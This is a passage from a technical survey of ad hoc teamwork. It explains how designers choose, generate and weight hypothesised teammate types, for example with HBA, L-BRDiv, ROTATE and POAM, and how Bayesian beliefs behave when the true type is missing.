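Leader-follower-trigger agents try to play a target sequence of joint actions, such as both players choosing A and then both choosing B. A leader plays its part as long as the other player does, and punishes any deviation by holding the other player's payoff as low as possible. Instead of punishing, a follower jumps to a random point in the sequence and continues from there. After the first deviation, a trigger agent switches permanently to its maximin strategy, which secures the highest payoff it can guarantee itself.

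To co-evolve decision trees, the computer keeps a pool of trees for each player, tests random trees from one pool against random trees from the other, and breeds from those that score well. A tree's score depends on its payoffs and on how much it differs from the rest of its pool. Without the second criterion, the trees tend to become nearly identical. Each tree maps the other player's last three actions to one action. There are eight possible sequences of three actions, so the trees can express at most $2^8 = 256$ different rules, apart from their opening moves.

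Co-evolved neural networks come from a similar process. Each network takes both players' last two actions as input and outputs the probability of choosing one of the two available actions, so these types can behave randomly.

All three methods spare the expert work, but each limits which teammates can appear in the set. Breeding by payoff favours players who do well against other evolved players, and probably leaves out clumsy or eccentric ones. A decision tree cannot represent the earlier teammate in the small game who helps in every odd round and never in an even one. If the learner always plays Safe, the tree's input is the same three actions each time, so its output never changes. The networks can come close to this pattern because their input also includes the teammate's own last actions. In larger tasks, designers can use reinforcement learning to train a population of artificial teammates.

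### The cost of removing near-duplicates

Keeping the average overlap between types low is sensible advice if the true type is in the set, because near-identical types waste planning time. But if the true type may be missing, a near-duplicate can be valuable because it may be the closest available substitute.

Suppose the designer of the small game starts with three types, which help with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and removes the 0.7 type because it resembles the 0.9 type. The learner then meets a teammate who helps with probability 0.6. If the teammate helps in 60 of the first 100 rounds, this record is over a thousand times more probable under the 0.9 type than under the 0.2 type. The learner therefore relies on the 0.9 type and plays Joint, expecting 1.26 per round. It averages only 0.84, while Safe would earn 1. If the designer had kept the 0.7 type, the learner would have favoured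 that type, valued Joint at 0.98 and correctly played Safe, even though the 0.7 type is also wrong.

As a safeguard, the designer can compare the types' best responses before removing one. The best responses to the 0.9 and 0.7 types differ, so the designer should keep both. Joint is the best response to both the 0.8 and 0.9 types, so the 0.8 type is safer to remove.

Average overlap can also mislead because it depends on the history used to measure it. Consider a teammate who never helps and one who helps only if the learner played Joint in the previous round. In a record where the learner always played Safe, these types have the maximum overlap of 1. Yet the learner's best response is Safe with the first type and, in a long enough game, Joint with the second. A designer who removes either type based on that record loses a distinction that affects how the learner should play.

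### When one type hides different teammates

Designers also shorten the list by grouping similar teammates under one type and training a single response for the group. In *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023) identify a risk they call type confounding. In the worst case, the response that looks best for the type is the worst one for every teammate in it.

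One of their examples uses real medical data on two treatments for kidney stones. The patient plays the part of the teammate, and the choice of surgery is the learner's policy. The figures are the numbers of patients who recovered:

| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

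Open surgery has the higher recovery rate for both small and large kidney stones, but closed surgery looks better overall because doctors used it mostly for small stones, from which patients recover more often. The same can happen in training if the learner tries one policy mainly with easy teammates. The policy then looks better than it is because of the teammates it was tried with. More data will not correct the error if each policy is still tried with the same mix of teammates.

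Their method, CTCAT, gives each result a weight:

$$w(\pi, n) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \theta)}{P(\pi \mid \theta, n)}$$

The numerator is how often the learner uses policy $\pi$ with type $\theta$, and the denominator is how often it uses that policy with individual $n$. In the medical data, doctors chose open surgery for half of all patients but for only 24.4 per cent of those with small stones. Each result of open surgery on small stones therefore receives a weight of 0.5/0.244, or 2.05. For open surgery on large stones, the weight is 0.65. The weighted recovery rates are 83 per cent for open surgery and 78 per cent for closed surgery, which correctly ranks open surgery first. When Xing and colleagues trained learners on these data, CTCAT's estimates were 84 and 79 per cent. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, gave estimates of 77 and 83 per cent and so wrongly ranked closed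 surgery first.

Xing and colleagues also tested CTCAT in a game where two predators must catch the same prey. The learner had four policies to choose from, one of which was the best response to every teammate in the type. They then varied how often each teammate appeared in training. Four existing ad hoc teamwork methods tended to choose whichever policy the skewed sample favoured, while CTCAT's choices stayed consistent. Letting the learner watch its teammate for up to 15 steps before choosing improved most of the other methods by about 10 per cent, but they remained about 40 per cent behind CTCAT.

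The correction works only if the designer knows which individual produced each result and one response suits everyone in the type. If small and large stones required different operations, no weighting would make one treatment good for both, and the designer would have to split the type.

HBA avoids this error because it calculates its response from a type's action probabilities instead of comparing past scores. But careless grouping can still make its response worse. Suppose the designer fits a single type to equal amounts of play from teammates who help with probability 0.9 and teammates who help with probability 0.2. That type helps with probability 0.55, so the learner plays Safe with everyone. With the more helpful teammates, it scores 0.26 less per round than it could.

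### Setting the priors

After choosing the types, the designer must decide how probable each one is before play begins. Researchers commonly give them all the same probability, which might seem harmless because a few observations can quickly change the beliefs. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) tested whether the choice of prior matters in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, which compared ten automatic ways of setting priors.

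This is the study of 78 repeated games mentioned earlier. In each game, both players rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties, and they agree on the best outcome in 21 of the games. HBA's ten types were the other player's true type and nine generated by one of the three methods above. Play lasted 100 rounds when the other player was a generated type and 10,000 when it was one of two learning algorithms. Both algorithms predicted HBA's next action from how often it had taken each action before, and one also used both players' actions in the previous round. For the learning algorithms, the study left out games in which one action was always best for the other player, since that player would never adapt to HBA, leaving 48 games.

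Two of the ten priors served as baselines. The uniform prior gave all types equal probability, and the random prior gave nearly all the probability to a random half of them. Four others favoured types that could lead to good outcomes:

$$P(\theta) \propto \psi(\theta)^{10}$$

Here $\psi(\theta)$ is a measure of payoff over the first five rounds if HBA plays its best response to type $\theta$. Depending on the prior, this is HBA's own payoff, the other player's, their sum or their product. The exponent magnifies small differences. If HBA could earn 15 against one type and 12 against another, the ratio of 1.25 becomes 9.3, and the two types get priors of 0.90 and 0.10.

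The last four priors use the same four measures but are meant to limit how much HBA can lose by preparing for the wrong type. In the small game, a learner that prepares for the 0.2 type when the 0.9 type is true plays Safe and loses 0.26 per round. If it prepares for the 0.9 type when the 0.2 type is true, it plays Joint and earns 0.28, a loss of 0.72. The prior that minimises the worst expected loss gives the 0.9 type a probability of only 0.27. With this prior, a learner must see help in the first two rounds before it tries Joint, while with equal priors it needs to see help in only one. The calculation assumes that the learner picks one type at random and prepares only for that one. HBA weighs all the types together, so the limit on its losses may not hold.

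The priors affected long-run payoffs for every kind of type and opponent, in both classes of game, even though HBA identified the true type in fewer than 20 rounds in most cases.

The effects were also consistent. Priors that favoured types HBA could earn a lot against tended to raise HBA's own payoff, while priors based on the other player's payoff raised that player's payoff and the joint total. The random prior did not differ consistently from the uniform one, so the benefit did not come just from concentrating belief on fewer types. Albrecht and colleagues compare the effect to optimism under uncertainty. HBA starts by playing as if the other player were a favourable type. It continues as planned if this is right, and otherwise soon identifies the true type and adjusts.

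That last step is possible because the true type was in the set in every game. If the type were missing, the other player would probably still adapt to HBA's first moves. But HBA could no longer recover from a bad guess by identifying the true type, so an optimistic prior might do more harm. The study did not test this, and its results support optimistic priors only for designers who are confident that their set is complete.

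### The cost of planning

The final check is whether the learner has time to plan with its given types. In a game with two players and two actions each, there are four joint actions per round and $4^h$ possible sequences over $h$ rounds. The version of HBA that played the prisoner's dilemma against visitors looked up to ten rounds ahead, giving about a million possible sequences. Three foragers with five actions each have 125 joint actions per step, and therefore almost two million possible sequences over three steps. In their foraging simulation with three players, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore sampled just ten imagined sequences of up to 30 steps after each real move.

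Adding types increases computing time much less than planning further ahead does. If the program works out each sequence once and averages the types' predictions along it, doubling the number of types roughly doubles the time, while looking twice as far ahead squares the number of sequences. A designer short of computing time will therefore usually reduce it more by sampling or planning less far ahead than by removing types, which might be needed as substitutes for a missing one.

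The planning depth also changes how much the priors matter. In the study of 78 games, planning further ahead sometimes reduced their effect because HBA could plan a recovery from a poor start. In other cases it increased their effect, because some types behave alike in the next few rounds and differ only later. HBA then opened differently under different priors only when it planned far enough ahead to include those later rounds. A designer who changes the planning depth should therefore test the priors again.

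## Generating teammates to cover the needed responses

The 0.8 type was safe to remove from the small game's list because its best response, Joint, is also the best response to the 0.9 type. A designer can build the whole set on this principle by listing every response the learner might need and finding one teammate for each, rather than listing every way a teammate might behave. The set may then omit the true type but still cover the best response to it.

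In the small game, a teammate could help with any fixed probability between 0 and 1, but the agent needs only two responses, Joint when that probability is above the 0.714 threshold and Safe when it is below.

### The minimum coverage set

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, turn this idea into a definition. Let $V(\rho, \beta)$ be the expected total payoff when the learner follows policy $\rho$ and the teammate follows behaviour $\beta$. A set $C$ of learner policies is a coverage set if it contains a best response to every possible teammate:

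$$\forall \beta \;\; \exists \rho^* \in C: \quad V(\rho^*, \beta) = \max_{\rho} V(\rho, \beta)$$

A coverage set is minimum if removing any policy would leave some teammate without a best response. In the small game with fixed probabilities of help, the minimum coverage set is {Safe, Joint}.

The size of the set depends on which teammates the designer considers possible. Suppose the small game lasts 20 rounds and a teammate may help in any fixed pattern of rounds. Each of the $2^{20}$ patterns, just over a million, then needs its own response. No policy can be the best response to two of them, because the learner sees identical play until the first round in which the patterns differ, and in that round Joint is best against one and Safe is best against the other. Covering responses therefore saves work only if many behaviours share a best response.

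### How L-BRDiv generates teammates

Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, Lagrangian Best Response Diversity (L-BRDiv), searches for $K$ pairs, each consisting of a teammate $\beta_i$ and a response $\rho_i$. It maximises the total payoff of the pairs,

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{K} V(\rho_i, \beta_i)$$

subject to two conditions for every $i$ and every other index $j$:

$$V(\rho_j, \beta_i) + \tau \le V(\rho_i, \beta_i) \qquad\qquad V(\rho_i, \beta_j) + \tau \le V(\rho_i, \beta_i)$$

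The left condition requires each teammate to earn more with its own response than with any other response in the set. The right condition requires each response to earn more with its own teammate than with any other teammate. The small positive margin $\tau$ prevents duplicates, because duplicates would earn the same.

The earlier matching game, in which two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match, shows how this works. If the teammate plays A with probability $p$, the learner earns $p$ per round by playing A and $1-p$ by playing B. A is therefore a best response to every teammate with $p$ of at least 0.5, and B to every teammate with $p$ of at most 0.5. With $K = 2$, L-BRDiv's solution is an always-A teammate and an always-B teammate, each paired with the matching response:

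| | Always-A teammate | Always-B teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 1 | 0 |
| Learner plays B | 0 | 1 |

Both conditions hold for any $\tau$ up to 1. Under this objective, the algorithm picks an always-A teammate over one who plays A 60 per cent of the time, because the first pair earns 1 per round and the second only 0.6. If neither player reacts to past play, no third pair can satisfy the conditions, because a response that mixes A and B never earns more than the better of the two pure responses.

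In the small game, Safe earns 1 with every teammate, so it cannot meet the condition on the right, which requires it to earn more with its own teammate than with another. L-BRDiv's conditions therefore rule out the set {Safe, Joint}, although this is the minimum coverage set. The conditions are better suited to games in which the players must match each other's conventions than to games in which the learner has a safe option.

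L-BRDiv represents the teammates and responses as neural networks and gives each condition a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

1. The algorithm picks one response and one teammate at random, and they play together.
2. If the two belong to the same pair, reinforcement learning adjusts both networks to raise their joint payoff. If they belong to different pairs, it adjusts them to lower it, and the multipliers determine how strongly.
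3. After every ten such updates, the algorithm raises the multipliers of conditions that the networks violate and lowers the others towards zero.

The designer then trains a new learner against the $K$ finished teammates.

Two earlier methods, BRDiv and LIPO, also reward high payoffs within pairs and low payoffs between them, but they use one constant weight $\alpha$ for all pairs. Rahman and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game in which both players choose A, B or C and receive these payoffs:

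| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The best response to each action is the same action, so the learner needs three responses. BRDiv gives the correct set a score of $22 + 56\alpha$. But a set that contains A once, B twice and no C scores $22 + 64\alpha$, because payoffs between its pairs are lower overall. BRDiv therefore ranks the set with the duplicate higher for every positive $\alpha$, as does LIPO. L-BRDiv rejects that set because the two copies of B violate its conditions.

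### What the tests found

Rahman and colleagues compared the three methods in this matrix game and three grid worlds. In Cooperative Reaching, two players earn a reward when they arrive at the same corner at the same time. The weighted version also gives smaller rewards when they arrive at certain pairs of different corners. In their version of level-based foraging, two players must collect three items together, which they can do in six orders.

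| Task | Responses needed | Found by L-BRDiv | Found by BRDiv and LIPO | Test teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Weighted Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 4 | fewer than 4 | 15 |
| Level-based foraging | 6 | 4 or 5 | fewer than L-BRDiv | 8 |

The test teammates followed hand-written rules, and the researchers repeated the process four times for each method. Learners trained on L-BRDiv's teammates received significantly higher returns in every task except Cooperative Reaching, where those trained on BRDiv's teammates did slightly better. In that task, agents get no reward for choosing mismatched corners, so the older methods do not favour duplicate teammates.

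The matrix game is small enough to calculate how much reward a learner loses by lacking a response. Three of the six test teammates each always play one action, and the other three each play one action 70 per cent of the time and split the rest equally among the others. A learner that best responds to all six would average 6.63 per round, while one that never plays C could average at most 6.12.

In these tests, the researchers set $K$ to 3, 4, 4 and 6, exactly the number of responses each task requires. The comparison is fair because all three methods received the same $K$, but L-BRDiv would lack the advantage of a correct $K$ in an unfamiliar task, where the designer would have to guess it.

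### Telling which response is needed

A learner that has every response it needs must still work out from its teammate's actions which one to use. In the matching game, the always-A and always-B teammates cover both responses, but they make poor types for HBA because the product posterior becomes undefined once the real teammate has played both actions, as it did with the earlier player who switched between A and B.

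The designer can fix this by giving the two types probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for playing A. With equal priors, HBA then chooses whichever action the teammate has played more often. If the teammate plays A 60 per cent of the time, HBA picks the wrong response with probability 0.4 after one observation, 0.25 after 11 and about 0.1 after 41. In this game, a wrong response lowers the payoff least with the teammates who are hardest to classify, and with this teammate the loss is 0.2 per round.

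Sometimes the learner has to act before it has any evidence about its teammate. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which two players simultaneously pick up one of two objects and succeed only if they choose different ones. Two responses cover every possible teammate, but the task ends after one move, so the learner cannot observe its teammate before choosing between them. It therefore cannot match the best response to both a teammate who always takes the first object and one who always takes the second.

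Identifying teammates was difficult in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, because the only helpful information the learner observed was the reward at the end of each episode. They therefore used a learner whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. The quality of the generated teammates also affected recognition. In Cooperative Reaching, some of L-BRDiv's teammates occasionally wandered away from their corner, and the learner trained with them was less decisive about which corner to head for.

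### Generating teammates the learner struggles with

L-BRDiv finishes its teammates before the learner starts training, so it cannot take account of which teammates the learner finds difficult. ROTATE instead alternates between training the learner and generating a new teammate that exposes its current weaknesses. It measures a weakness by cooperative regret, the difference between what a teammate could achieve with its best response and what it achieves with the learner:

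$$\mathrm{CR}(\rho, \beta) = V(\mathrm{BR}(\beta), \beta) - V(\rho, \beta)$$

A learner that plays Safe with the 0.9 type in the small game has a regret of 0.26 per round. ROTATE searches for the learner with the smallest worst-case regret over all competent teammates. A teammate counts as competent if it can reach a set payoff with its best response.

Without this restriction, the generator could produce teammates who simply ruin the task whenever their partner departs from a particular routine. They cause high regret but teach the learner little about cooperating with anyone it is likely to meet. Wang and colleagues therefore add $\lambda$ times the teammate's best-response payoff to the generator's objective. They prove that any teammate that maximises this objective satisfies

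$$V(\mathrm{BR}(\beta), \beta) \ge \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 1} R^{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda + 1} R^{\min}$$

where $R^{\max}$ is the highest payoff any team can achieve and $R^{\min}$ is the lowest that any teammate can cause with the current learner. With $\lambda = 1$, the teammate's best-response payoff is at least halfway between the two.

This guarantee covers only play from the start of the task. Their example is a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if its partner comes too close. Its best partner keeps its distance, so the robot counts as competent, but any partner who comes too close loses its help. ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from every state that the teammate visits with either the learner or its best response. To do this, it can let the learner and teammate play for a while and then replace the learner with the best response.

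Wang and colleagues tested this change in a five-round game in which each player could choose a sabotage action that cost the team 1 and ended the episode. When they measured regret only over whole episodes, the generated teammate was almost certain to choose sabotage in over a third of the game's 341 non-terminal states. With ROTATE's objective, the probability of sabotage was near zero in all 341.

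The main experiments used level-based foraging and five kitchens from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. Each task had 9 to 13 unseen test teammates, some trained by two other algorithms and some programmed by hand. Over six training runs, ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, a kitchen where each cook can complete dishes almost independently, the best method trained the learner with teammates who tried to minimise its payoff. Intermediate competence weights worked best. Higher weights produced more cooperative training teammates and higher scores in training, but lower scores with the test teammates.

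ROTATE also assumes that a teammate's action depends only on the current state. If the state doesn't record the learner's move in the previous round, ROTATE cannot generate a teammate who helps only when that move was Joint. The assumption therefore excludes many teammates who learn or who react to the learner.

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) again aims to cover different behaviours, but uses a language model to generate them. The model writes many descriptions of playing styles, selects the best and turns each into a program. It then checks records of each program's play against the description, and a separate model suggests corrections. The learner then trains with these programs, practising more with those it plays badly with.

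In all four tasks, PopGen's learner had a higher average reward with scripted teammates than learners from four other methods, and a higher reward with its worst teammate. In the predator-prey task, its worst-case reward was 1.33, compared with 1.07 for the next best method. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. In foraging, the scores were 0.76 and 0.73, a difference well within the variation between runs, and in Overcooked the worst-case reward of 31.2 had a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs. PopGen also selects for differences between teammates' descriptions, so two teammates with different descriptions may still call for the same response.

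### Replacing the list with a learned representation

Other methods replace the list of types with a neural network that summarises the teammate's behaviour as a vector of numbers. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, introduce one called POAM, for teams in which the designer may control several members. An encoder turns a controlled agent's own observations and actions so far into a vector $e$. During training, two further networks use $e$ to predict the other members' observations $o$ and actions $a$, and all three networks learn to minimise

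$$\lVert \hat{o}(e) - o \rVert^2 - \log p(a \mid e)$$

where $\hat{o}(e)$ is the predicted observation. The second term penalises low probabilities for the observed actions, which also reduce a type's likelihood under the product posterior. The policy receives $e$ along with the current observation, so it can adjust to the teammate. Unlike a choice from a list, the vector can take values between those of the training teammates, and its predictions improve during an episode as more evidence arrives.

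Wang and colleagues trained POAM with five teams, each produced by a different learning algorithm, on a predator-prey task and four StarCraft battles. They then tested it with teams that the same algorithms had produced from new random starting points. POAM scored lower with these unfamiliar teams, but still significantly higher than a version without the encoder in three of the five tasks, and slightly higher in the other two. When they held two of the five algorithms out of training, POAM again generally did better than the version without the encoder.

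Such a test is more informative when the teams differ more. In the predator-prey task, teams trained with the QMIX algorithm scored 23.3 on their own but only 4.35 on average when mixed with teams from the other algorithms. In the largest StarCraft battle, the corresponding scores were 19.9 and 18.3, so there was little to gain from recognising unfamiliar teammates. That battle was also one of the two tasks in which the encoder made only a small difference.

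*PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a learner that encodes recent states as a normal distribution over vectors and draws one at random. This vector guides a diffusion model, which starts from a random action and refines it step by step into the action the learner takes. Chan and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single way of cooperating, while a diffusion model can keep several, such as passing the ball or shooting. But this variety helps only if the learner picks the right option for its teammate. In the matching game, a learner that chooses between A and B at random earns 0.5 per round with any teammate.

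Chan and colleagues generated four populations of teams and trained them to differ from one another. PADiff learned from three of these and was tested with twelve policies from the fourth, split into a group of four and a group of eight. Across three tasks and both groups, PADiff scored on average 35 per cent higher than the best competing method. Much of this gain comes from foraging, where scores were so low that small increases, from 0.080 to 0.130 and from 0.065 to 0.117, were large in percentage terms. The average gain in the other two tasks was 17 per cent. These figures compare PADiff with other methods that faced the same unfamiliar teammates, so they do not measure how much unfamiliar teammates lower its score.

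### The training population as a hypothesised set

Training against a population still requires the designer to guess which teammates might appear. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) observes that such methods need the teammates' policies in advance, recordings of their behaviour, or a model that can generate them.

In the standard approach, the designer draws training teammates from the population with equal probability and maximises the learner's average payoff. An ideal learner for this objective would start with equal probability on each training teammate, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and account for what it might still learn about its teammate when planning. The later form of HBA does the same if its types are the training population and it can plan to the end of the task. Drawing some teammates more often amounts to changing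 the prior.

In the ROTATE experiments, the Fictitious Co-Play method did especially well with held-out teammates whose training process was similar to that of its own population, probably because they resembled teammates it had trained with.

If a teammate does something that no member of the population would do, the product posterior becomes undefined, so the designer can at least detect the problem. A neural network still produces a vector and an action, although its training objective doesn't constrain either in this case. The action may be sensible if the network has learned something general about cooperation, but the designer can't tell from the vector whether the teammate resembles anyone in the population.

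## What the beliefs do when the true type is missing

If none of the hypothesised types is true, the learner usually still ends up almost certain of one of them. It settles on the type that best predicts the teammate's actions, which is not always the type that leads to the best response.

### Belief as a running sum

Dividing the posterior of one type by the posterior of another cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms then turns the product of action probabilities into a sum:

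$$\ln \frac{\Pr(\theta_1 \mid H^t)}{\Pr(\theta_2 \mid H^t)} = \ln\frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)} + \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \ln \frac{\pi(H^\tau,a^\tau,\theta_1)}{\pi(H^\tau,a^\tau,\theta_2)}$$

The left side is the log-odds of $\theta_1$ against $\theta_2$. It is zero when the learner considers both types equally likely, and each additional unit, called a nat, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the small game with Safe and Joint, each round of help adds ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50 nats, to the log-odds of the 0.9 type against the 0.2 type, and each round without help subtracts ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08 nats. A round without help shifts the log-odds more because its probability under the 0.9 type is only 0.1.

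Suppose the teammate takes each action $a$ with the same probability $p(a)$ in every round, whatever happened before. By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum then approaches

$$\sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a,\theta_1)}{\pi(a,\theta_2)} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \theta_2) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \theta_1), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \theta) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{\pi(a,\theta)}$$

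KL divergence is the average log-likelihood that the learner loses per observation by predicting with $\theta$ when $p$ is true. It is zero for the true type and positive for any type that predicts differently. The log-odds therefore drift at a steady average rate towards the type with the smaller divergence.

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the posterior concentrates on the set of candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This set may contain more than one candidate. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) add a rate in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. If every type in a group has a divergence at least $\rho$ above the minimum, the learner's total belief in that group eventually shrinks about as fast as $e^{-\rho t}$.

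A longer list of types does not change this. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that the posterior concentrates near the KL minimisers even when no finite number of parameters can describe the candidates. Shalizi (2009) extended the result to some cases where observations depend on earlier ones.

### When the nearest type gives the wrong action

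In the earlier example of a teammate who helps with probability 0.6, the learner wrongly settled on the 0.9 type and played Joint. The two types' divergences explain why:

$$\mathrm{KL}(0.6 \,\|\, 0.9) = 0.6 \ln \tfrac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln \tfrac{0.4}{0.1} = 0.311$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(0.6 \,\|\, 0.2) = 0.6 \ln \tfrac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4 \ln \tfrac{0.4}{0.8} = 0.382$$

The 0.9 type is closer to the true type, so its log-odds rise by an average of 0.071 nats per round, reaching an expected value of about 7 after 100 rounds. The learner then plays Joint and earns 0.84 per round, while Safe would earn 1. It would have played Safe if it had believed in the less accurate 0.2 type.

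The learner can take a long time to settle into this mistake. After 100 rounds the log-odds have a standard deviation of 17.6, much larger than their expected value. The learner plays Joint with a probability of 62 per cent after 100 rounds, 90 per cent after 1,000 and 98 per cent after 2,500. It therefore gets worse with experience. It earns 1 in the first round by playing Safe, but its expected payoff per round eventually falls to 0.84. A designer who tested it for only 100 rounds would underestimate the loss.

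The two types are equally far from the truth when the teammate helps with probability 0.580. Above that rate the learner settles on the 0.9 type and plays Joint, but Joint is worthwhile only above 0.714. The learner therefore ends up playing the wrong action whenever the true rate is between 0.580 and 0.714.

Adding a type that helps with probability 0.5 solves most of this problem. Its divergence from the 0.6 teammate is only 0.020, so the learner soon favours it, values Joint at 0.70 and plays Safe. The 0.5 type is also false, but it leads to the right action. The learner now switches to the 0.9 type only when the true rate exceeds 0.732, which is much closer than before to 0.714, the rate above which Joint is better. It chooses wrongly only between these two rates, where it plays Safe and loses at most 0.03 per round, compared with up to 0.19 without the 0.5 type.

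Adding a type can also lower the learner's payoff. Adding the earlier 0.7 type also corrects the learner's play with the 0.6 teammate, but the learner prefers this type when the true rate is 0.8 as well. It then values Joint at 0.98 and plays Safe, although Joint would earn 1.12. The table shows the learner's long-run action and average payoff per round with each set.

| True help rate | Best response | Types 0.9, 0.2 | Types 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | Types 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 |
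|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Safe, 1.00 | Safe, 1.00 | Safe, 1.00 | Safe, 1.00 |
| 0.6 | Safe, 1.00 | Joint, 0.84 | Safe, 1.00 | Safe, 1.00 |
| 0.72 | Joint, 1.01 | Joint, 1.01 | Safe, 1.00 | Safe, 1.00 |
| 0.8 | Joint, 1.12 | Joint, 1.12 | Joint, 1.12 | Safe, 1.00 |

A designer choosing types should therefore check where the learner will switch from one type to the next, as well as how close the types are to likely teammates. In this game, the switch between a type that calls for Safe and one that calls for Joint should be near 0.714.

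A learner's confidence is also a poor guide to how much it knows. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, which presents the PLASTIC framework, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues score a learner's knowledge of its teammates from −1 to 1. Perfect predictions score 1, predictions no better than treating all actions as equally likely score 0, and worse ones are negative. The score uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a smoothed, symmetric variant of KL divergence. They generally expect scores between 0 and 1, because a learner should be uncertain rather than confident and wrong. But a learner that has settled on the 0.9 type when the true rate is 0.6 scores −0.47, so it predicts worse than if it had treated both actions as equally likely.

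The source of the hypothesised types affects how close the nearest one is likely to be to the true type. In one of Barrett and colleagues' tests, the teammates were 29 predator programs that students had written for a game of catching prey. The learner's knowledge score was 0.301 with models learned from all the students' programs, 0.280 without the model of the current teammates, and 0.098 with four hand-written types. The students had all worked on the same assignment, which may be why models of the other students' programs worked almost as well.

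### When types reach zero

KL divergence is infinite if a type gives probability zero to an action that the teammate sometimes takes. If every type in the set does this, the belief has no nearest type to settle on. This is why the always-A and always-B types made the product posterior undefined in the earlier matching game. If the teammate plays A 60 per cent of the time, the probabilities of both types reach zero after 3.2 rounds on average, and HBA then has no basis for choosing an action.

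When a good type reaches zero and a bad one survives, the problem is harder to notice than an undefined posterior. Suppose the small game has one type that always helps and another that helps with probability 0.2, and the teammate helps in 99 per cent of rounds. The first time the teammate doesn't help, the learner permanently eliminates the type that always helps, even though that type is right 99 per cent of the time. The learner then plays Safe from then on, earning 1 per round where Joint would earn 1.39.

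Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, exclude these cases by assumption. They require at least one candidate model to give every possible observation a positive probability, and they allow a model that rules out a possible observation only if close neighbours of that model do not. In their example of what can go wrong without these assumptions, an agent chooses between two actions and considers two models. One model is exactly right about the second action but treats a possible outcome of the first as impossible. If the agent tries the first action once and sees that outcome, it discards the model for good, even if it takes only the second action from then on.

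The simplest repair is to add a little noise to every type:

$$\pi'(H, a, \theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(H, a, \theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}$$

$|A|$ is the number of actions the teammate has. The noise can be very small. If the type that always helps assigns a probability of one in a million to a lapse, a single lapse lowers its log-odds against the type that helps with probability 0.2 by 13.6 nats. Each round of help restores 1.6 nats, so nine such rounds make up for the lapse. With deterministic types and equal noise, the learner comes to favour the type that has made the fewest wrong predictions.

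Adding one completely random type to the set also keeps the posterior defined but is a weaker solution. In the matching game, this would be the only type with nonzero probability once the teammate had played both actions. The learner would then value A and B equally and ignore the evidence that the teammate prefers A.

Deterministic types are common in practice. They include two of Barrett and colleagues' four hand-written predators, one of which simply heads for the nearest free cell next to the prey. PLASTIC protects types like these by limiting how much weight a type can lose in one observation. After the teammate takes action $a$, the learner multiplies the weight of each type by

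$$1 - \eta\,\big(1 - \pi(H, a, \theta)\big)$$

and rescales the weights to add up to one. With $\eta = 1$ this is the ordinary Bayesian update. With $\eta = 0.5$, a type that ruled out the observed action loses half its weight before rescaling, and it can recover later.

This bounded-loss update is equivalent to updating on noisy types. With two actions and $\eta = 0.5$, the learner updates its beliefs as if each type chose its action by a fair coin flip two thirds of the time. It updates its belief in the 0.9 type as if that type helped with probability 0.633, but still plans with 0.9.

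With so much noise, the learner can reject the true type even when it is in the set. Suppose the set contains a true type that helps with probability 0.6 and a false type that helps with probability 0.9. The learner updates its beliefs as if these probabilities were 0.533 and 0.633. Since 0.633 is closer to the true rate of 0.6, the learner settles on the false type and plays Joint. Under the ordinary product posterior, it would have settled on the true type and played Safe. Strong protection against zero likelihoods therefore removes the guarantee that the learner will settle on the true type when it is in the set, while a small amount of noise weakens that guarantee much less.

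A designer who expects the true type to be missing may accept this trade-off. Bervoets, Faure and Renou, who study Berk's setting, argue that departing from Bayes' rule can benefit a learner whose candidates may all be wrong, even without other players to influence.

### Types at equal distance

If two types tie for the smallest divergence, the belief may never settle. In Berk's original example, as Esponda and Pouzo retell it in their 2026 chapter, a learner watches tosses of a fair coin but thinks the probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. Each toss moves the log-odds up or down by ln 3, or 1.10 nats, with equal probability. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk without drift, which reaches arbitrarily high and low values. Whatever the prior, the learner becomes almost certain of one type, then almost certain of the other, and so on forever.

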